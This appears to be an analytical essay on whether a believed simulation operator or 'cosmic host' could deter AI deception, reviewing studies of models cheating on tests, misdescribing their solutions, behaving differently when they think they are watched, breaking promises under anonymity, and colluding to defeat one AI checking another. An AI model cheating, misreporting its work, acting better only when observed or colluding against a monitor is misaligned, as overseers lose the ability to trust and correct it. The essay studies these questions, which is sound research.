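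A large community survey, *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, is more relevant to the question. Non-believers scored higher than believers on self-centred impulsivity and coldheartedness, but only the difference in coldheartedness reached the threshold for a small effect. The survey cannot show whether belief changes people or whether cold people are less drawn to religion. It also compares how common the traits are in each group, whereas Habdank needs evidence that belief restrains people who have these traits.

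### Would the threat deter an AI?

Here, saying that an AI system believes a claim means only that it reasons and acts as if the claim were true. Suppose an agent would gain 10 by deceiving its users, its overseers would not notice, and it counts being shut down as a loss of 1,000. By the same calculation as for a punishing god, the expected loss from deception exceeds the gain if the agent thinks the probability that it will lead to a shutdown is above 0.01.

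The agent can also imagine other operators, which makes this harder to achieve than it looks. One might be testing whether AI can outgrow its makers, and might shut down any simulation in which the AI stays obedient. If the agent gives a credence of 0.02 to the operator who punishes deception and 0.015 to the one who punishes obedience, honesty avoids an expected loss of 20 but adds one of 15. The net benefit of 5 is less than the 10 the agent would gain by deceiving. Philosophers raise the same objection to Pascal's wager, since there are many possible gods. Habdank concedes that a very capable AI might reject his story in favour of a simpler one.

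The threat also deters large crimes better than small ones. The operator ends the simulation if humanity's training is in danger, and one false expense report hardly endangers it. If an agent is 50% sure that the operator exists, and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that such an operator would end the simulation over this one lie, its expected loss is 0.0005.

For lesser offences, Habdank relies on milder interventions, in which the operator nudges events against the AI. An agent that offends and sees nothing happen then has evidence against such an operator. If it starts with a credence of 0.5 in an operator who responds to each offence with 20% probability, ten unpunished offences reduce that credence to about 0.1. Habdank suggests that an AI could count humanity's survival of past dangers as evidence that the operator helps us, but anyone alive to check would find that humanity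 had survived, with or without an operator.

Even a firm believer can misread what the operator wants. Habdank's operator is trying to develop "resilience under adversity", among other traits. An AI that took this seriously might conclude that curing a disease would spoil the training. Habdank accepts that an AI may misjudge the operator's aims and hopes that its uncertainty will make it hold back. In this case, though, holding back would do harm because the disease would go uncured.

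The proposal may also require developers to deceive the system. Habdank claims only that Simulation Theology might work, not that it is true, so to make an AI honest, developers would be teaching it something they do not believe. The AI could find out, because the proposal is public and explains the purpose of each article of faith. Developers could instead present the story as one unproven possibility, but that would give the AI little reason to believe it strongly. Whoever trains the belief also decides what the operator forbids, so a company could use the belief to protect itself, as the Nigerian madams used the priests' oaths.

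Habdank reports no results. He proposes four stages of testing:

1. Train an existing model on situations in which the purpose of the simulation is a reason not to deceive.
2. Examine the model's internal workings for signs of the belief, and see whether it holds up under hostile questioning.
3. Write the belief into the list of principles that some developers use in training.
4. Build it into a new model from the start.

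The belief would pass the test if it reduced deception more than existing methods do. Habdank recognises that a model might learn to recite the belief without acting on it, yet one of his measures is whether the model mentions the operator in its reasoning. A useful control would be a second model trained on the same examples of honest behaviour with the operator left out. If the two models were equally honest, the examples would explain the improvement and the belief would be unnecessary.

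### The cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2003 paper on the simulation hypothesis Habdank cites, also thinks AI may have to take account of more powerful beings. In a draft paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that humanity probably shares the cosmos with beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. He calls them the cosmic host. They might be simulators, very advanced civilisations in an infinite universe, superintelligent AIs or a god. He suggests that they may have norms, and that any superintelligence we build should respect them.

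Some of Bostrom's reasons are prudential, because how we act may affect how the host treats us. Others do not depend on any penalty. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger has a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to overrule them. Bostrom adds that the host probably knows more about morality than we do, if morality can be known.

Bostrom is not inventing the host to control anyone, so an AI that accepted his argument would not have been tricked. But he cannot choose the host's norms. He admits that we often do not know what they require, and raises the possibility that they give more weight to older or more powerful civilisations. An AI that followed the host's norms would be good for people only if those norms were good for people. Habdank avoids this problem by making humanity the whole point of the simulation, but that also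 makes his story look convenient.

Bostrom notes that some of the prudential reasons may depend on uncertainty, and that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have them. An AI that obeyed the host out of caution could likewise lose its reason to obey as it learned more.

### How models act when they think they are observed

A believed watcher can restrain a model only if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being watched. As of late 2026, there is evidence that some models do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which Anthropic's models could cheat. Telling the models in an added line that the test measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the comparison tentative because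 it used a single test environment and the work took only a couple of days.

Models that cheated less were not always more honest. Fable 5.2 at first seemed to cheat on almost none of a wider set of tests, but peralice then noticed that some of the model's descriptions of its solutions did not match the code.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate a lot, raising it if the stated purpose was right and lowering it if it was wrong. All six models also did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong purpose. This is a bad sign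 for Simulation Theology, because an AI could be certain that it was being watched and still behave worse because it misunderstood what the watcher was looking for.

Observation may also affect style more than conduct. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious. Their vocabulary became about 25% more varied over a debate when the prompt said that university researchers were evaluating it, and 21% more varied when the prompt said nobody was. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

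In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had language models play public goods games in groups of five. Each group had an elected manager who saw every contribution and could fine or reward the others. Before each round, the agents could announce what they would give. In one version, everyone saw whom the manager punished and why. In the anonymous version, a punished agent saw only that it had lost tokens, and the others saw nothing.

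| Model | Promises broken, punishment public | Promises broken, punishment anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that accountability keeps most models honest, but the differences are small. Five games of 20 rounds contain at most 500 promises, so 2.4% is at most 12 broken promises, and the study gives no margins of error. The manager also saw every contribution in both versions, so the agents were watched equally closely. The versions differed in how much the agents learned about the punishments.

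The threat of a fine can explain only a small part of the rise in cooperation that the same study credits to managers. Grok contributed something in 16% of rounds when it had no manager and could not talk to the other agents, and in all rounds when it had a manager and could talk. When it could talk but had no manager, it contributed in 95% of rounds.

### A program that cooperates with its copy

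In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way for selfish players to cooperate without a third party to punish them. It applies to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each.

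Now suppose that Ann and Bob each submit a computer program that will choose a move for them, and that each program can read the other's code before it moves. Ann's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this program CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

| Bob's program | Ann's CliqueBot plays | Bob's program plays | Ann gets | Bob gets |
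|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of CliqueBot | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | defect | defect | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| CliqueBot with one extra space | defect | defect | 1 | 1 |

Bob's best choice is to submit the copy, because any other program gets him at most 1. The same is true for Ann if Bob has submitted CliqueBot. Tennenholtz called a pair like this a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

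The arrangement still penalizes Bob, who loses 2 if he submits something else. But he can read the penalty in Ann's code, so he does not need to believe in a punisher. The arrangement also avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because Ann does better by carrying out the threat: defecting against a defector gets her 1 instead of 0.

Cooperation is not guaranteed, however. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so Ann and Bob have to agree on the same text beforehand. CliqueBot also defects against a program that always cooperates, and even against a copy of itself with one extra space.

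### Proof instead of copying

Later researchers replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof is short, and both players get 3. It defects against a program that always defects, because the proof system proves only true statements and so can't prove that the program will cooperate. For the same reason, no program can get DupocBot to cooperate and then defect against it. The spacing and names in the other program's code do not matter, as long as the proof fits within the length limit.

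Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, as Critch, Dennis and Russell proved in 2022. The result is not obvious because each bot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove that the first will, and so on.

If the statement "both copies cooperate" has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Anyone can confirm from the code that a proof would have this effect. The logician Martin Löb showed, in a theorem published in 1955, that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement itself. Critch and his colleagues adapted the theorem to proofs of limited length. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate and get 3 each, and neither player can gain by switching, since no program can exploit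 DupocBot.

Proofs of this kind are hard to find for all but the simplest programs. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to verify an opponent's arbitrary program. He recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

### Language models as readers

A language model can read code and judge what it will do without proving anything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced the names in the code. Those models are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may well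 do better.

With the payoffs above, an imperfect reader can still make cooperation the better choice. Suppose Ann's program cooperates with programs it judges to be cooperative, and its judgement is right with probability *a*. Bob gets 3*a* on average if his program cooperates and 5 − 4*a* if it defects, so cooperating is better for him when *a* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If *a* is 88%, he gets 2.64 for cooperating and 1.48 for defecting. This assumes that Bob cannot make a defecting program look more cooperative than it is.

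Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, and revise them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. They told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The copies told not to deceive lost only a moderate amount to the rest. In a simulation where successful types multiplied, a population of either non-deceivers or deceivers could sustain itself in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the copies told simply to maximise their payoff took over.

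This is weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied more on how the opponent had played. When the same players meet repeatedly, copying the other's last move can sustain cooperation even if no player can read another's code.

In Glass's game, each strategy is a short text in plain English instead of code. A language model reads both players' texts and decides whether the first player shares a sum equally or takes it all. The most successful of nine strategies was to share with anyone who would share with you. Eight of the nine, including itself, shared with it. Always taking came last, because only the strategy of always sharing gave it anything. Always sharing came second to last, partly because some of the other strategies did not share with players who shared with everyone.

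Rules in plain English avoid the problem of the extra space, but they can be misread. With the stakes Glass used, a player wrongly judged selfish loses about five times as much as he would by sharing once when he could have taken. If two players would each share only with someone who shares with them, sharing and taking are both consistent with their rules, and the model chose sharing.

Cooperation between AI agents can be bad for everyone else. Developers sometimes use one AI to check another's work, and the check fails if the two cooperate to hide mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this collusion as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and found that it increased as the agents learned more about each other. They therefore suggest controlling how much such agents can know about each other.

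### Code that can be read, and code that runs

A program equilibrium requires code that the other side can understand. The programs in these experiments were short, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. An agent can write a readable program to handle one deal, but that program binds the agent only in that deal. Everything else the agent does still depends on the language model.

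The code that Bob reads must be the code that runs. If Ann could show him CliqueBot but run a program that always defects, his copy of CliqueBot would cooperate and he would get 0, so he would have no reason to trust what she showed him. Ann and Bob could give their programs to a neutral operator, who lets each program read the other and then runs both. The operator does not have to watch or punish anyone, but both players have to trust him to run the programs they submitted. If Ann could pay him to run a different one, her commitment would be as easy to undo as the bet by Schelling's house buyer.
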